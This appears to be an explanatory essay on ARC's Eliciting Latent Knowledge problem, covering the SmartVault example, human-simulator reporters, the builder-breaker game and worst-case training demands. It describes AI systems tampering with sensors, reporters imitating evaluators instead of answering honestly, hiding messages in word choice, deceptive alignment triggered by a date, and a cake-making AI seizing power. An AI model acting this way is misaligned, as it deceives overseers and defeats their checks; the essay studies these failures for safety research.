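# Eliciting latent knowledge: does the worst-case demand come from training on the reporter's answers?

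## The predictor, the reporter and the two ways a reporter can answer

Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is the problem of training an AI system to tell people what it has worked out about the world, including facts they cannot check. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research group, posed the problem in December 2021 and rejected every solution for which it could describe a plausible failure. Does that strict standard follow from ARC's intention to use the answers to decide which AI actions to reward or approve, or does it have other grounds?

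In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explain the problem using an imaginary building, the SmartVault, whose only purpose is to keep one diamond safe.

### The SmartVault

The vault is full of sensors and actuators. The actuators are moving and switching parts that can block or trap a burglar. The vault's owner can watch the room through a camera but cannot operate the actuators well enough to stop a skilled thief, so an AI system operates them.

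The core of that system is the predictor, which takes the camera footage so far and a candidate sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show if the vault carries out those actions. People judge whether such forecasts look good. They can do this even when they don't understand the actions, because a picture of a diamond on a pedestal is easy to read. Another model learns to imitate these judgments, so that the system can score far more forecasts than people could look at. The system then searches through many candidate sequences, and the vault carries out the one whose forecast scores best.

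Suppose one candidate plan replaces the diamond with a glass copy. Say the best real defence stops the thief nine times in ten, so the predictor gives a 90 per cent chance that the camera will show what looks like a diamond tomorrow. It gives the plan with the copy 99 per cent, since a thief who already has the stone has no reason to come back. The judges score only the pictures, and glass looks the same as diamond in a photograph, so the search picks the copy. No part of the system needs to be hostile to the owner for this to happen, because the search selects for good pictures and a swap is sometimes the surest way to get one.

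*ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), a plain-language account on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, gives a cruder example, in which a photograph of the diamond is taped over the camera lens. Any plan that makes the sensors show a good outcome that has not happened counts as tampering. Christiano and colleagues recommend adding more cameras, which would help, but they do not want to depend on them against a search that can find very sophisticated plans.

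### What the predictor has worked out

Although the swap is not visible in the predicted picture, the predictor's computation must account for it, because a predictor that did not represent the copy would have no good basis for predicting a diamond-shaped object on the pedestal after the thief had gone. In this sense, Christiano and colleagues describe the predictor as "knowing" that the diamond is missing.

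Eliciting Latent Knowledge illustrates this by supposing that the predictor works as a Bayes net, a diagram in which each node stands for some fact (the voltage on a wire, whether the diamond is in the room) and arrows show which facts depend on which. The predictor fixes the nodes for the video so far and the actions, works out probabilities for all the others together, and reads the rest of the video off the result. If it predicts that the video will show a diamond because of tampering, the tampering has to appear somewhere among the inferred nodes. The report acknowledges that real neural networks are a good deal messier than this.

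In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) observe that the original report never specified from whose point of view knowledge is "latent", and they choose the questioner's. A fact is latent if the person asking cannot observe it directly, whether or not the AI can. In one of their examples, a drone streams data from its camera and its LiDAR, a laser range-finder, to a human operator. The operator gets the same data as the drone but can't interpret the laser readings, so the drone's software may have a far better idea of the size and distance of whatever is in front of the drone.

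"Knowledge" is harder to define. Christiano and colleagues give no formal definition and leave the final decision to human judgment, but they list signs that a system knows something. One is that the question concerns a real thing whose effects people roughly understand. Another is that some feature of the system's computation tracks that thing, which improves the system's predictions. The glass copy case easily meets both conditions.

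In this sense, the predictor can know something false. Friedl and colleagues call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it gives the value that the system's own model of the world makes most probable. ELK aims for honest answers. If the diamond has been replaced by a copy good enough to fool the predictor as well, a reporter that answers "the diamond is still there" meets that aim.

### Training a reporter on easy questions

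In the simplest design, the reporter is a second output attached to the predictor's internal computation, so it can draw on everything the predictor has inferred. It answers questions asked in ordinary language, such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" If the answer is no, people can discard the plan without understanding how the diamond would have disappeared.

Nobody can label the questions that matter most, because a good swap fools the people who would write the labels. The obvious method, ARC's baseline, therefore trains the reporter on episodes that people can understand. A weak AI runs the vault, and people can follow its plans just by watching the video and reading the actions. Some of its plans tamper with the sensors, but so clumsily that everyone notices. People say what happened in each episode, and the reporter is trained to match the answers they feel sure of. The hope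 is that it will go on answering well in episodes that nobody can follow. Christiano had described this recipe in an earlier post, *a naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, in which an AI makes money for its owner and also has to answer questions such as why Alice has just wired $1,000 into the account.

It is reasonable to hope that the reporter will put into words what the predictor has already worked out, since that may be the easiest way to answer a question about what happened. A reporter that does so is a direct translator. Suppose the predictor keeps a record of what is at every point in space, while a person thinks in terms of "in the vault", "in the robber's pack" or "out of the country". The direct translator finds the diamond's coordinates and picks the phrase that fits them. *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's short announcement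 of the report, describes the core difficulty as learning how to map an AI's model of the world onto a human's.

But another reporter, the human simulator, would do just as well in training. It takes the forecast video and the actions from the predictor, ignores everything else the predictor has inferred, and computes what a person would conclude from that evidence.

Write t(x) for the direct translator's answer about episode x, and h(x) for what a human would conclude. The labels come from humans, so training penalises a reporter r by adding up its disagreements with h:

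L(r) = Σ ℓ(r(x), h(x)), summed over the training episodes,

where ℓ is zero when the two answers match and positive when they differ. In every easy episode the human has understood what happened, and so has the predictor, so t(x) = h(x) throughout and L(t) = L(h) = 0. Adding more easy episodes changes nothing.

If a labeller makes even one confident mistake, t(x) and h(x) differ in that episode, and training penalises the direct translator but not the human simulator. Christiano and colleagues estimate that if an honest reporter took 10,000 examples to learn, the labels' error rate would have to be well below one in 10,000. They still treat labelling errors as a side issue, because they see several plausible ways to eliminate them and because the baseline can fail even on perfect data.

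Friedl and colleagues have since proved a version of that last point. They call the unwanted reporter the "evaluation simulator", because whatever marks the answers need not be a human. If the marker makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, and the training method has no preference among agents that perform optimally on the training data, the method may produce the evaluation simulator. In their example, an engineer labels pieces of code as correct or incorrect and gets every label right. An AI trained on these labels may have learned to recognise correct code, or to recognise code that this engineer would pass, and nobody can tell which until someone writes a bug the engineer would miss. If the marker does make mistakes in training, and they follow a pattern the AI can learn, every agent that performs optimally is the evaluation simulator.

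The proof assumes that the AI and its developers describe the world with the same variables, so ambiguous data is enough to cause the problem even without a gap between alien and human concepts. The theorem's weakness is that it shows only what training may produce. Actual training is more likely to produce some perfect scorers than others, and the theorem doesn't show which.

Christiano and colleagues do not claim to know whether training would produce the direct translator or the human simulator. A simpler rule is often easier to learn, which favors the direct translator if the predictor's concepts are close to ours, since the predictor has already done the hard part. If its concepts are far enough from ours, a rule for translating them could well be more complicated than a rule for imitating a person who watches a video. Astral Codex Ten picks out the report's example of a predictor that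 represents the world as atoms, where even "the diamond" corresponds to a long list of separate entries. *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* adds that an AI whose main task involves predicting people already has most of a human simulator.

### Ten thefts

*ELK prize results*, the Alignment Research Center's write-up of its contest for solutions, describes a series of thefts that shows exactly where the two reporters start to give different answers. In each theft, a robber puts up a screen in front of the camera, plays a film on it of the room with the diamond in place, and takes the diamond while hidden behind the screen. The screen takes one second to go up on the first attempt, half a second on the next, then a quarter, and so on. Suppose the camera takes 300 frames a second, or one about every 3.3 milliseconds.

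In the first attempt, the screen slides into view over some 300 frames, and anyone who watches the video concludes that the diamond is gone. The human simulator reaches the same conclusion from the same frames. The direct translator doesn't need the frames, because the predictor represents the diamond as being in the robber's bag. Both answer "no", which matches the human label, so training penalizes neither.

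By the ninth attempt, the screen goes up in about four milliseconds. That is still longer than the gap between frames, so at least one frame shows the screen partly raised, and a careful viewer will find it. The tenth attempt takes about two milliseconds, which a robber with good timing can fit into the gap, so that one frame shows the diamond and the next shows a film of it.

| | Attempt 1 (1 second) | Attempt 9 (about 4 ms) | Attempt 10 (about 2 ms) |
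|---|---|---|---|
| Where the diamond is | With the robber | With the robber | With the robber |
| What a careful viewer believes | Stolen | Stolen | Safe |
| Direct translator: "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" | No | No | No |
| Human simulator: same question | No | No | Yes |

The tenth theft is almost the same as the ninth, except that a screen moved a little faster, so the direct translator's answer stays the same while the human simulator's changes to "safe". People cannot detect this in advance from the labelled data. Either they see that they cannot be sure about the tenth episode and leave it out, or they label it "safe", and the wrong label counts in favour of the human simulator. If the owner ends up with a human simulator, the search can still succeed by fooling the camera, because the reporter's answer will agree with the picture.

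Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, used a method that resembles ARC's baseline. They trained language models to read another model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it processes text, and to answer plain-English questions about them. The training tasks were simple ones with known answers, such as whether a review was positive or a statement was true. The test was harder and used models that other researchers had trained to keep a secret. On models that hint at a secret word without ever saying it, the oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, against 4 per cent for the best earlier method of reading a model's internals. So training on easy questions carried over somewhat to harder ones, in a setting where the experimenters knew every secret and could mark the answers.

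*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem called text inversion. An oracle can reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that, as any reader of the text could. Like a human simulator, such an oracle relies on the visible evidence and ignores whatever the model has concluded. The likeness is only partial, since the oracle isn't imitating anyone's beliefs and its answers may be right. The paper's remedy was to split transcripts of a model's reasoning in two and train the oracle to answer questions about the second part using activations from the first, with questions chosen to be hard to answer from the first part's text alone. This change alone raised the oracle's score on the paper's benchmark from 0.244 to 0.310, where zero means chance. It works because anyone can check the answers against the second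 part of the transcript, whereas the tenth theft leaves nothing similar to check against.

### Why only narrow questions

ARC limits the problem to "narrow" questions, which already mean something to the person asking and have a right answer that is unambiguous to anyone who understood what had happened. "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" is a narrow question, but "Is this outcome good?" is not.

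Suppose someone replaces a chair piece by piece between 7:05 and 7:06 with parts that look identical. Christiano and colleagues do not need a reporter to settle whether it is still the same chair, but the reporter must not say that the chair looks the same because nothing has happened to it, which is false whichever way that question is settled. They care about why things look normal. A later note by Christiano, the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, restates the diamond heist in these terms. Ordinarily the diamond looks the same from frame to frame because light keeps bouncing off the same stable arrangement of atoms. If a robber swaps in a fake between two frames, it looks the same because the robber studied the original and built something that reflects light in the same way.

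The restriction is partly a choice of research method. Arguments about what an AI "really knows" can go on indefinitely, and researchers don't need to have them while every proposed method still fails on clear cases like the stolen diamond. A method that failed only on borderline questions would already be a great advance.

Christiano and colleagues also think that narrow answers may be enough for safety. Whether people are alive and healthy usually has a clear answer, and if the answer ever becomes borderline, something has already gone badly wrong. Harder questions about what sort of future is worth having could wait until people have had time to grow wiser, provided that AI systems keep them safe in the meantime.

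ARC acknowledges that a reporter that answers narrow questions may describe anything outside human understanding as chance, including a clever plan that works for reasons people cannot follow. In its example, a brilliant marketer with an interest in paperclips chooses a ten-second advert that leads a viewer, five years later, to devote himself to making them. No narrow question about those five years would reveal anything wrong. ARC tentatively suggests comparing the many futures that look equally good to the viewer beforehand, in most of which he watches some other advert and never takes to paperclips, and distrusting the one that stands out.

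## What "worst case" means in ARC's work

ARC rejected the baseline because training might produce a human simulator, and it did not estimate how likely that was. This is worst-case reasoning, but "worst case" can refer to several things. A reporter may give bad answers because training turned out badly, because an unusual situation came up, or because some process was selecting for its mistakes. A method can protect against any one of these without protecting against the other two.

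### Training outcomes, situations and pressure

A method meets the demand about training outcomes if it produces an honest reporter however the predictor represents the world, and whichever reporter training finds among those that fit the data. Christiano and colleagues define worst-case ELK in this sense, as getting an AI to report what it knows "no matter how SGD shapes its mind internally". SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, is the standard way to train a neural network, and it changes the network's internal numbers a little at a time in whatever direction reduces the error.

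Suppose a method reliably produces a direct translator, whatever the predictor is like inside, except that the translator always says the diamond is safe if two particular alarms go off within the same millisecond. One plan in a billion sets off both alarms this way. The method does well if the worst case is taken over training outcomes, since every run produces a reporter that is honest in almost every episode. It fails if the worst case is taken over situations, because the reporter can be wrong when both alarms go off together. It also fails under optimization pressure, because a planner that scores ten billion varied plans will come across about ten that set off both alarms, and if one of those swaps the diamond for glass, the reporter will still say the diamond is safe.

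The demand about situations applies to one finished reporter, which must not give a clearly bad answer in any situation, however rare. Suppose a predictor happens to store the diamond's location in one group of numbers, and a reporter reads the location from there and is right in every episode. The same method, applied to a larger predictor, would have produced a human simulator, so the method fails the demand about training outcomes. It can also fail under pressure. If the owner keeps training the predictor and adds a bonus whenever the reporter says the diamond is safe, the predictor may come to store the true location somewhere else and leave "on the pedestal" in the old place, where the reporter still reads it.

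A reporter meets the demand about pressure if it stays accurate while some process, such as a search through plans or further training of the predictor, selects for a particular answer. Suppose a reporter's only mistake is to say, in thick fog, that the diamond is gone when it isn't. A search for plans that make the reporter say the diamond is still there gains nothing from this mistake. Suppose also that the predictor needs the numbers the reporter reads to forecast the video, so further training can't make them inaccurate without ruining the forecasts. Pressure then does no harm. But the reporter is still wrong in thick fog, and if the method found those numbers by luck, the next run may produce a human simulator.

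The demands about situations and pressure partly overlap. If a reporter is right in every situation, a search through plans has no mistakes to find, so only further training, which changes the predictor, can make the reporter go wrong.

The low probability of a bad outcome offers much more protection in some of these cases than in others. A planner will choose the one bad plan in a billion if that plan has the best score. Training with accurate labels does not select for dishonest reporters in this way, so if nine runs in ten would give a direct translator, someone who trains once has a 90 per cent chance of getting one. ARC nevertheless requires training to succeed even in unlikely cases. Christiano and colleagues say that if a predictor happens to work like their Bayes net, the training method is "not allowed to fail", however unlikely such a predictor may be, because methods that work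 on today's systems may stop working too suddenly for anyone to replace them.

### The builder and the breaker

ARC's researchers apply this standard through a game with two roles, and one person can play both. The builder proposes a training method. The breaker invents a test case, which specifies how the predictor works internally and how people answer questions. The builder then says what a good reporter would do in that case, and the breaker describes a bad reporter that training could produce instead.

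The builder can still attack the scenario by asking for more detail, pointing out a contradiction, or arguing that training would favour the good reporter. If that works, the breaker has to find another case; otherwise, the builder needs a new method. Both sides usually leave a lot vague, as mathematicians do in informal proofs, but expect to be able to fill in the details if challenged. The game could end with a method that nobody can break on paper, which would then be ready for experiments, or with a test case that defeats every method and makes people doubt that ELK is possible.

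The baseline lost to the human simulator because its labels came from people watching a video. In the next round, the builder has a trusted operator write the labels instead. The operator runs the vault by hand, tries to fool people who are watching, and then says what really happened.

Suppose a person could think of 100 weaknesses in the camera's software. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42, and builds a plan around number 9. An observer thinks of numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of any of them, and concludes that the diamond is safe. The operator labels the episode "stolen". A reporter that imitates the observer gets this episode wrong, while the direct translator gets it right, as long as the predictor has recognised the trick.

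The breaker answers with a reporter that works much harder than any observer but has no concepts that people lack. It checks all 100 weaknesses and finds number 9. Going through every possibility in this way would take an impossible amount of computation in general, so the breaker settles for a reporter that makes the best inference it can within human concepts. Call its answer b(x), and let the labels now be the operator's. The breaker argues that

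L(b) = L(t),

so training has no reason to prefer the direct translator. Here is the argument. As with the glass copy, a predictor that correctly forecasts a picture of the diamond must have identified the hack behind it. Since the hack came from a human idea, an equally thorough inference within human concepts would identify it too. The new reporter errs only where the predictor has also missed the trick, and there the direct translator errs as well.

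The two reporters give different answers once a stronger AI runs the vault. The AI might find an attack that uses a fact about transistors no human knows to corrupt the camera's memory under conditions that look harmless. The direct translator would report the theft, but the other reporter would report that all is well, because no amount of inference within human concepts would reveal the attack.

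An obvious objection is that the labels came from operators, who generally know what their own plans do, so a reporter that imitates operators might infer that whoever made this plan knew about the tampering. Christiano and colleagues reply that a human operator could only have found the transistor attack by chance, and would have been as surprised by it as the observer. They admit that chance isn't the most likely explanation. A likelier one may be worse, for example that someone has killed the operator and a more intelligent AI is choosing the actions. They keep the counterexample anyway, because a model that has never seen anything so improbable could plausibly generalise in the way they describe.

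### What the breaker must show

The breaker can invent almost any inner workings for the predictor but has much less freedom with the question and the answer. To win, the breaker has to argue that the model gave a bad answer "despite knowing better".

The model must understand the question. It is enough if the model can predict what people would say about almost any hypothetical case, because it then has all it needs to work out what they mean by "diamond" or "in the room".

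In a counterexample, the reporter's answer must be unambiguously wrong, so ARC keeps to narrow questions. The breaker can use a case where someone quickly swaps the diamond for a fake, but not a borderline one, such as someone replacing the diamond's atoms one by one over many years.

The model must also know that its answer is wrong. The clearest evidence is that it correctly predicts the visible effects of an event while answering that the event did not happen.

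These conditions exclude many strange cases. Suppose an AI understands that viruses cause flu, but its owners believe in miasma, or bad air. Christiano and colleagues would not accept a wrong answer about miasma as a counterexample, because the owners' theory isn't good enough to make the question clear. So a solution must handle the worst case for how a predictor might work, but it doesn't have to explain everything the predictor knows.

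### The cost condition

Christiano and colleagues compare every proposal with an "unaligned benchmark", the system people would get if they trained only for the task and ignored honesty. A solution must take a similar amount of computation to train and a similar time to run, and do the task about as well. They want the extra computation to be small, and ideally to grow more slowly than the benchmark's. Otherwise, people would have an economic reason to build the dishonest system.

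The next round depends on this condition. After the transistor attack, the builder proposes using AI assistants to teach people more about the world, so that operators can plan and label more sophisticated attacks. The breaker grants that the assistants are honest and work well, but questions the cost of all this learning. For example, training a more powerful successor to AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's AI system for predicting the shapes of proteins, could well be far cheaper than training a system that can also explain why a particular protein folds as it does. If the budget lets people learn only part of what the predictor has learned, a bad reporter can make the best possible inference using that part. It will look honest in training and miss any tampering that depends on the rest.

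Without the resource limit, this counterexample would fail, because people could keep studying until they understood everything the predictor relies on. The operator round doesn't depend on the limit, since the operator has no idea of the relevant physics. A builder could also defeat the protein argument while keeping the limit, by showing that people can learn whatever gradient descent learns with about the same resources. Christiano and colleagues don't rule this out, but they do not see how a builder would show it.

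The builder can also try to stay within the budget by searching directly for the change to human concepts that would let people predict best. The breaker replies that the best set of concepts might not include "diamond" or "robber". People who adopted it could forecast the video accurately and still be unable to say whether anyone had stolen anything.

### No plausible failure story

The game grew out of a broader approach Christiano described in *My research methodology* (2021). He wanted to avoid "egregious misalignment", in which an AI strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. A method failed his test if anyone could tell a plausible story in which it led to egregious misalignment, or show that it was uncompetitive. When readers asked what counted as plausible, he said a story is "plausible until proven implausible", which he called a pretty low bar.

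Stories are sometimes too implausible to count. In one, an AI learns to simulate the world atom by atom and reads its forecasts of the video directly from the simulated computer that stores them. Christiano noticed that this was impossible, because the real computer is part of the world and would have to simulate itself in full detail. But the problem came back when he changed the story so that the AI reasoned about some things in a rough, high-level way and still used concepts unfamiliar to people. He concluded that this version could probably happen.

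Another reader asked how the test differed from ruling out everything logically and physically possible. Christiano replied that he saw a spectrum and no need to draw a firm line. As research goes on, the most plausible remaining failure should become less plausible, until nobody could take it seriously.

In ARC's contest for ELK proposals, one group of entrants suggested rewarding a reporter when its answers helped another AI, for example to guess the predictor's internal state, because honest answers would supposedly be the most useful. The judges pointed out that a reporter could give the answers a human would expect and hide the useful information in its choice of words. ARC thought such hidden channels were almost always available, so a proposal that failed this way earned only an honourable mention, worth $1,000.

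Some entrants blocked this trick by removing variations in wording and checking answers against one another. To defeat their proposals, the judges had to assume that a reporter could encode messages in facts nobody can check, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. They considered this a substantive further pessimistic assumption, and proposals that forced them to make it won between $5,000 and $20,000. ARC awarded 32 prizes from 197 proposals. A prize meant that breaking the proposal required a new idea or a more pessimistic assumption. The winning approaches still failed in the worst case, since the judges described counterexamples to them too.

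Even a method that survived every failure story would not be proven safe. In *My research methodology*, Christiano expected at best some convincing arguments and several years of failed attempts to find a plausible failure. He thought experiments could still reveal problems nobody had anticipated. Experiments would also be needed to measure costs, because an argument on paper may not settle whether the safe system is 1.01 times or 101 times as expensive.

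Christiano put the chance of finding a method that passes this worst-case test at 25 to 50 per cent. In the ELK report, he gave perhaps a 50 per cent chance that a worst-case solution to ELK was possible, and a 25 per cent chance of major progress within a year. His co-authors had different views. He compared the task to theoretical computer science, where in his experience people surprisingly often either solve a problem or understand why they can't. If every method failed, he thought researchers would probably at least have found some simple situations where egregious misalignment seemed unavoidable.

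### Rare failures

The ELK report sets aside one kind of rare failure, where a reporter answers correctly "unless the year is 2022", in which case it says "banana". Christiano and colleagues expect ordinary regularisation, meaning adjustments to training that discourage needlessly complicated rules, to prevent this.

ARC's later work treats a very similar failure as a serious concern. In *Low probability estimation*, a talk on ARC's research, Hilton (2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Such a model might be deceptively aligned, meaning it has harmful aims and behaves well in training to pursue them later. Regularisation that removes the banana rule, which serves no purpose, might still leave a rule about when to start misbehaving, because that rule would serve the model's aims.

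Testing is a poor way to find failures like this. If a model does something catastrophic on one input in a trillion, a billion random tests have only about a one in a thousand chance of revealing it. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* gives the example of an AI engineering assistant and a detector that flags any dangerous suggestion it makes. Developers can search for inputs that trigger the detector and train the assistant not to respond to them dangerously, but users may try inputs the developers never considered or search harder than the developers did. Wu and Hilton (2024) add in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that a change in the kind of input a model receives can make rare behaviour much more common. For example, a model that misbehaves only in 2032 would do so on every input that year, even though no realistic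 input today would trigger the behaviour.

ARC hopes to estimate these probabilities from the structure of the network, without finding any bad inputs. Suppose the detector goes off only when the assistant's suggestion scores too high on all of 20 measures. If researchers can identify what makes each score high, find that each cause occurs one time in 100, and treat the causes as independent, they can estimate the probability as (1/100)^20, or 10^−40, which is far too small to measure by sampling. When ARC described the approach, its methods had not yet done better than importance sampling, which favours inputs likely to cause the rare event and then corrects for that bias.

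The Alignment Research Center connects this work to the SmartVault. An expert thief, or the vault's own AI, might bungle the tampering and get caught one time in a trillion. If developers could estimate that probability and train the vault to reduce it, they might get a system that defends its sensors without ever being shown an example of sophisticated tampering. This worst-case standard differs from the one in the builder-breaker game, where one plausible way for training to go wrong is enough to reject a method and nobody needs to estimate its probability, as the researchers are trying to do here.

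### Tools that survive training

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, separates training pressure from the other demands in *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* (2022), which ranks tools for understanding neural networks by difficulty. One of his two main distinctions is between tools that only have to work when people inspect a finished model and tools that keep working when people train the model on the tools' results. If a tool shows that a model cares about gold coins, developers could train the model until the tool no longer shows this. A tool that is "robust to training" would stop showing it only if the model had stopped caring about the coins.

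In Hubinger's other distinction, "worst case" has yet another meaning. Worst-case tools can settle whether something is present anywhere in a network, such as knowledge of a particular fact, while best-case tools explain some parts of it, such as what one component does.

On Hubinger's list, level 3 tools keep working when developers train on their results, but they cover only parts of a model, so they can't rule out a problem elsewhere in it. Level 4 tools cover the whole model, but they only have to work on the kinds of models that normal training produces, and they may fail once developers train on their results. Hubinger writes that a level 4 tool could potentially solve ELK. Tools don't both cover the whole model and keep working under such training until level 6.

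Levels 4 and 6 assume that the model isn't deceptive in the sense of Hilton's example. At levels 7 and 8, the tools must also work on a model that is trying to evade them, which Hubinger expects to be harder than coping with gradient descent. Gradient descent can change every number in the network and has far more computation available, but it proceeds by small local steps that people may be able to follow, whereas a deceptive model could plan. Relying on level 4 is a problem because its tools assume a non-deceptive model but can't establish that a model is non-deceptive.

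ARC's definition of worst-case ELK does not exclude deceptive models, so it asks for more than Hubinger's level 4. But the ELK report focuses on the simpler problem of translating between the predictor's concepts and human ones. The report leaves open whether this translation problem accounts for 50 per cent of the remaining difficulty or 5 per cent.

Neither Hubinger's level 4 nor ARC's formal statement of the problem requires a reporter to stay honest while people train the predictor on its answers. A method that worked for every possible predictor would still help a lot with this, because training on the answers would only produce another predictor, and people could use the method again to train a new reporter for it. But the old reporter would not be guaranteed to stay honest, and its answers would have been shaping the predictor until people trained the new one.

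## The uses ARC had in mind for the reporter

How robust a reporter must be depends on how people use its answers. Christiano and colleagues describe two main uses. In the SmartVault, the answers determine which plan the vault carries out, and the predictor stays unchanged. In the larger project behind the SmartVault, people use the answers in a reward for training a new AI.

### Rejecting plans in the SmartVault

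With a reporter, the judges no longer have to score a forecast on its picture alone. Suppose three forecasts all appear to show the diamond, but the first comes from an ordinary defence, the second from a plan that leaves a glass copy, and the third from a plan that feeds the camera a recording. Asked whether the diamond is still on the pedestal, a direct translator answers yes for the first and no for the other two. The judges lower the scores of those two, and the search then runs on the new scores. Christiano and colleagues want to keep this powerful search while removing its incentive to undermine the sensors.

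The search varies only the actions. The predictor learned to forecast by matching what the camera later showed, and nothing in the vault's design adjusts the predictor to make the reporter's answers more favourable. Christiano confirmed this in a comment under the Alignment Research Center's 2022 post on anomaly detection. He wrote that, for simplicity, both the post and the ELK report assume "literally selecting actions by looping over each possible action", or some cleverer search, and that the difficulty comes from the search.

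ARC's formal statement of the problem lets people train the predictor and the reporter together. But joint training rewards answers that match what people know happened in the easy episodes, and gives no extra reward for answering "safe".

A practical vault would blur the distinction a little because it could not loop through every plan. It might instead train a policy, a model that proposes actions, on earlier plans' scores. The reporter's answers would then help train the policy, though still not the predictor. Christiano and colleagues say they would care about ELK for each extra model of this kind, but they leave such models out because they don't think the basic picture changes. They also note that people may have to train the predictor in rounds, on increasingly sophisticated plans. If the vault's own search supplied those plans, the reporter's earlier approvals would affect which episodes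 the predictor learned from.

ARC's advice for someone who had to cope with a powerful AI at short notice also uses reporters to approve plans. It suggests training many reporters in different ways and treating an action as problematic if any of them reports tampering, even if all the others disagree. A reporter that did well in training and fails later is probably a human simulator, so its mistake will be to miss tampering, not to raise a false alarm. ARC adds that this argument fails if anyone trains the reporters to say alarming things or to disagree for the sake of variety.

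### The cake-making AI

The more ambitious use is for outer alignment, the problem of choosing a good objective for an AI to pursue. Christiano and colleagues hope that ELK could help build "a reward signal that we would be happy for an AI to maximize".

Their example is deliberately silly. Suppose that the most efficient way to train an extremely intelligent AI is to have it make cakes. The AI, Cakey, bakes repeatedly and gets a score from 1 to 10 for how delicious each cake is. Once it is clever enough, it launches a coup and sets up a surveillance state that forces everyone to rate its cakes 10 for the rest of time. ARC would like to have the skills and knowledge that Cakey would have gained, without training an AI to maximise cake scores. The plan, in rough outline, has four steps:

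1. Search for instructions that would let a person, working with AI assistants, make cakes as delicious as Cakey's would have been.
2. Solve ELK for whatever the instructions contain. The most useful instruction may be opaque, such as a recommendation to run a certain physics simulation, so people need a way to translate the simulation into facts they care about, such as whether anyone in it is alive.
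3. Write a procedure that the assisted person can follow to score predicted futures, using both the world model from step 1 and the translation from step 2. The scores should favour futures that keep people safe, preserve their options and leave the final decisions to future humans.
4. Train a reward model to imitate these scores, and use it to train a new AI, "Hopefully-Aligned-Cakey".

The same steps would work for any other reward based on consequences. Christiano and colleagues see potential problems in all four steps, but think that much of the difficulty is in step 2. They also accept that the new AI could be deceptively aligned, so even a perfect reward would not remove the danger.

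Step 4 uses the reporter's answers as a training signal, but only indirectly, through a person's scores and a reward model. The training changes the new AI, while the reporter reads the world model from step 1. The new AI might learn to bring about futures that the reporter wrongly reports as safe, much as the vault's search might find such futures. But as long as people don't change the world model, this training can't affect what the reporter reads.

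The separation disappears if one network both acts and holds the knowledge. Christiano and colleagues say that people could use the reward for model-free reinforcement learning, which trains an AI directly on rewards, without a separate predictor for planning. They add that the ELK problem carries over to such AIs almost unchanged. Training on the reporter's answers would then alter the same network that the reporter reads. In his 2022 comment, Christiano guessed that this case was "probably not very different" from the search, though he said he hadn't thought about it as much. The change to the network is at least one difference, but whether it justifies the worst-case demand needs a separate argument.

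ARC has since changed its methods but still wants a training signal. *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* (2024) says that ARC no longer pursues most of the approaches in the ELK report. Christiano returned to lead ARC in 2026, and in *returning to arc* he describes a plan to explain how a neural network produces its behaviour in training, predict from this how it will behave elsewhere, and use the predictions to "define a better loss function". A loss function is the quantity that training tries to reduce. The plan in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account by an ARC researcher, also ends in training, with researchers estimating how often a model would cause a catastrophe and training it until the estimate was acceptably small.

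### Choosing whom to trust

A reward for a powerful AI has to rank whole futures, but whether a future is good is not a narrow question. In an appendix, Christiano and colleagues suggest that a person could instead use the answers to narrow questions to decide whom they would trust to judge the distant future.

Suppose an AI is considering whether to lock its owner's door tonight. It predicts what the owner would be like tomorrow in each case, and today's owner asks ordinary questions about both versions. If leaving the door unlocked leads to a version who has missed a meal, and locking it leads to one who has eaten, today's owner will probably prefer to hand the decision to the one who has eaten. That future owner then chooses someone else to hand it to, from all the futures the AI is considering. The AI has to predict this choice because the future owner doesn't exist yet. After many such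 steps, the chain reaches people who have learned enough to hold views about the far future, and the AI takes the action it predicts the last of them would like best.

The AI mostly has to keep these people safe and gain resources and influence that they can use once they have decided what they want. It doesn't need to know in any detail what that will be. Each handover can introduce a small error, but Christiano and colleagues answer that people already run this risk whenever they make a choice that affects who they will become.

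A more specific worry is that the AI might find it easier to manipulate future people into being easily satisfied than to serve them well. So under the proposal, no one judges a future they are living in.

Even so, narrow answers might not be enough, because the AI would also have to say what its owner would answer next week if the AI did one thing now and another later. Christiano and colleagues think it fairly plausible that such questions will remain open even after someone solves narrow ELK. The ARC researcher prefers a more local version, in which an AI helps its user stay safe and learn, and leaves hard questions to the user's future self. The same account calls this the most neglected part of ARC's agenda, so the argument that narrow questions suffice is still only a sketch.

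### Five uses, from the most pressure to the least

The more times a process tries to get a particular answer from a reporter, the more pressure the reporter is under, and that pressure is harder to resist if the process can change the network the reporter reads. Ranked on this basis from most pressure to least, the uses are reward in training, labelling or filtering training data, plan approval, advice to a person, and audit.

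When the reporter's answers are used as reward in training, they help set the score an AI receives for its actions. Training may run for millions of episodes, each pushing the AI towards whatever earned a good answer. If the reporter reads that same AI, training also changes what the reporter reads. ARC discusses this use directly, in the cake example and in its remarks on model-free reinforcement learning.

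Labelling and filtering use the reporter's answers earlier, to prepare the training data. For example, developers might run the reporter once over a million recorded episodes, throw out every episode in which it reports tampering, and train a model on the rest. The model will learn from any tampering the reporter missed, but the answers are fixed before training begins, so changes to the network can't improve them. If developers repeat the process many times, using the latest model to produce each new batch of episodes, the filter starts to resemble a reward.

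ARC does not treat labelling or filtering as a separate use. The closest case in the ELK report is a footnote about a reporter that can answer only one fixed question. Christiano and colleagues suggest that if people came to trust this reporter, they could train a more general one to agree with it. ARC's 2022 post describes a similar case, in which a model turns against its users after deployment. If a detector caught the model doing this, developers could shut it down and retrain it on that example. The detector would identify the example, but people would still have to supply the correction.

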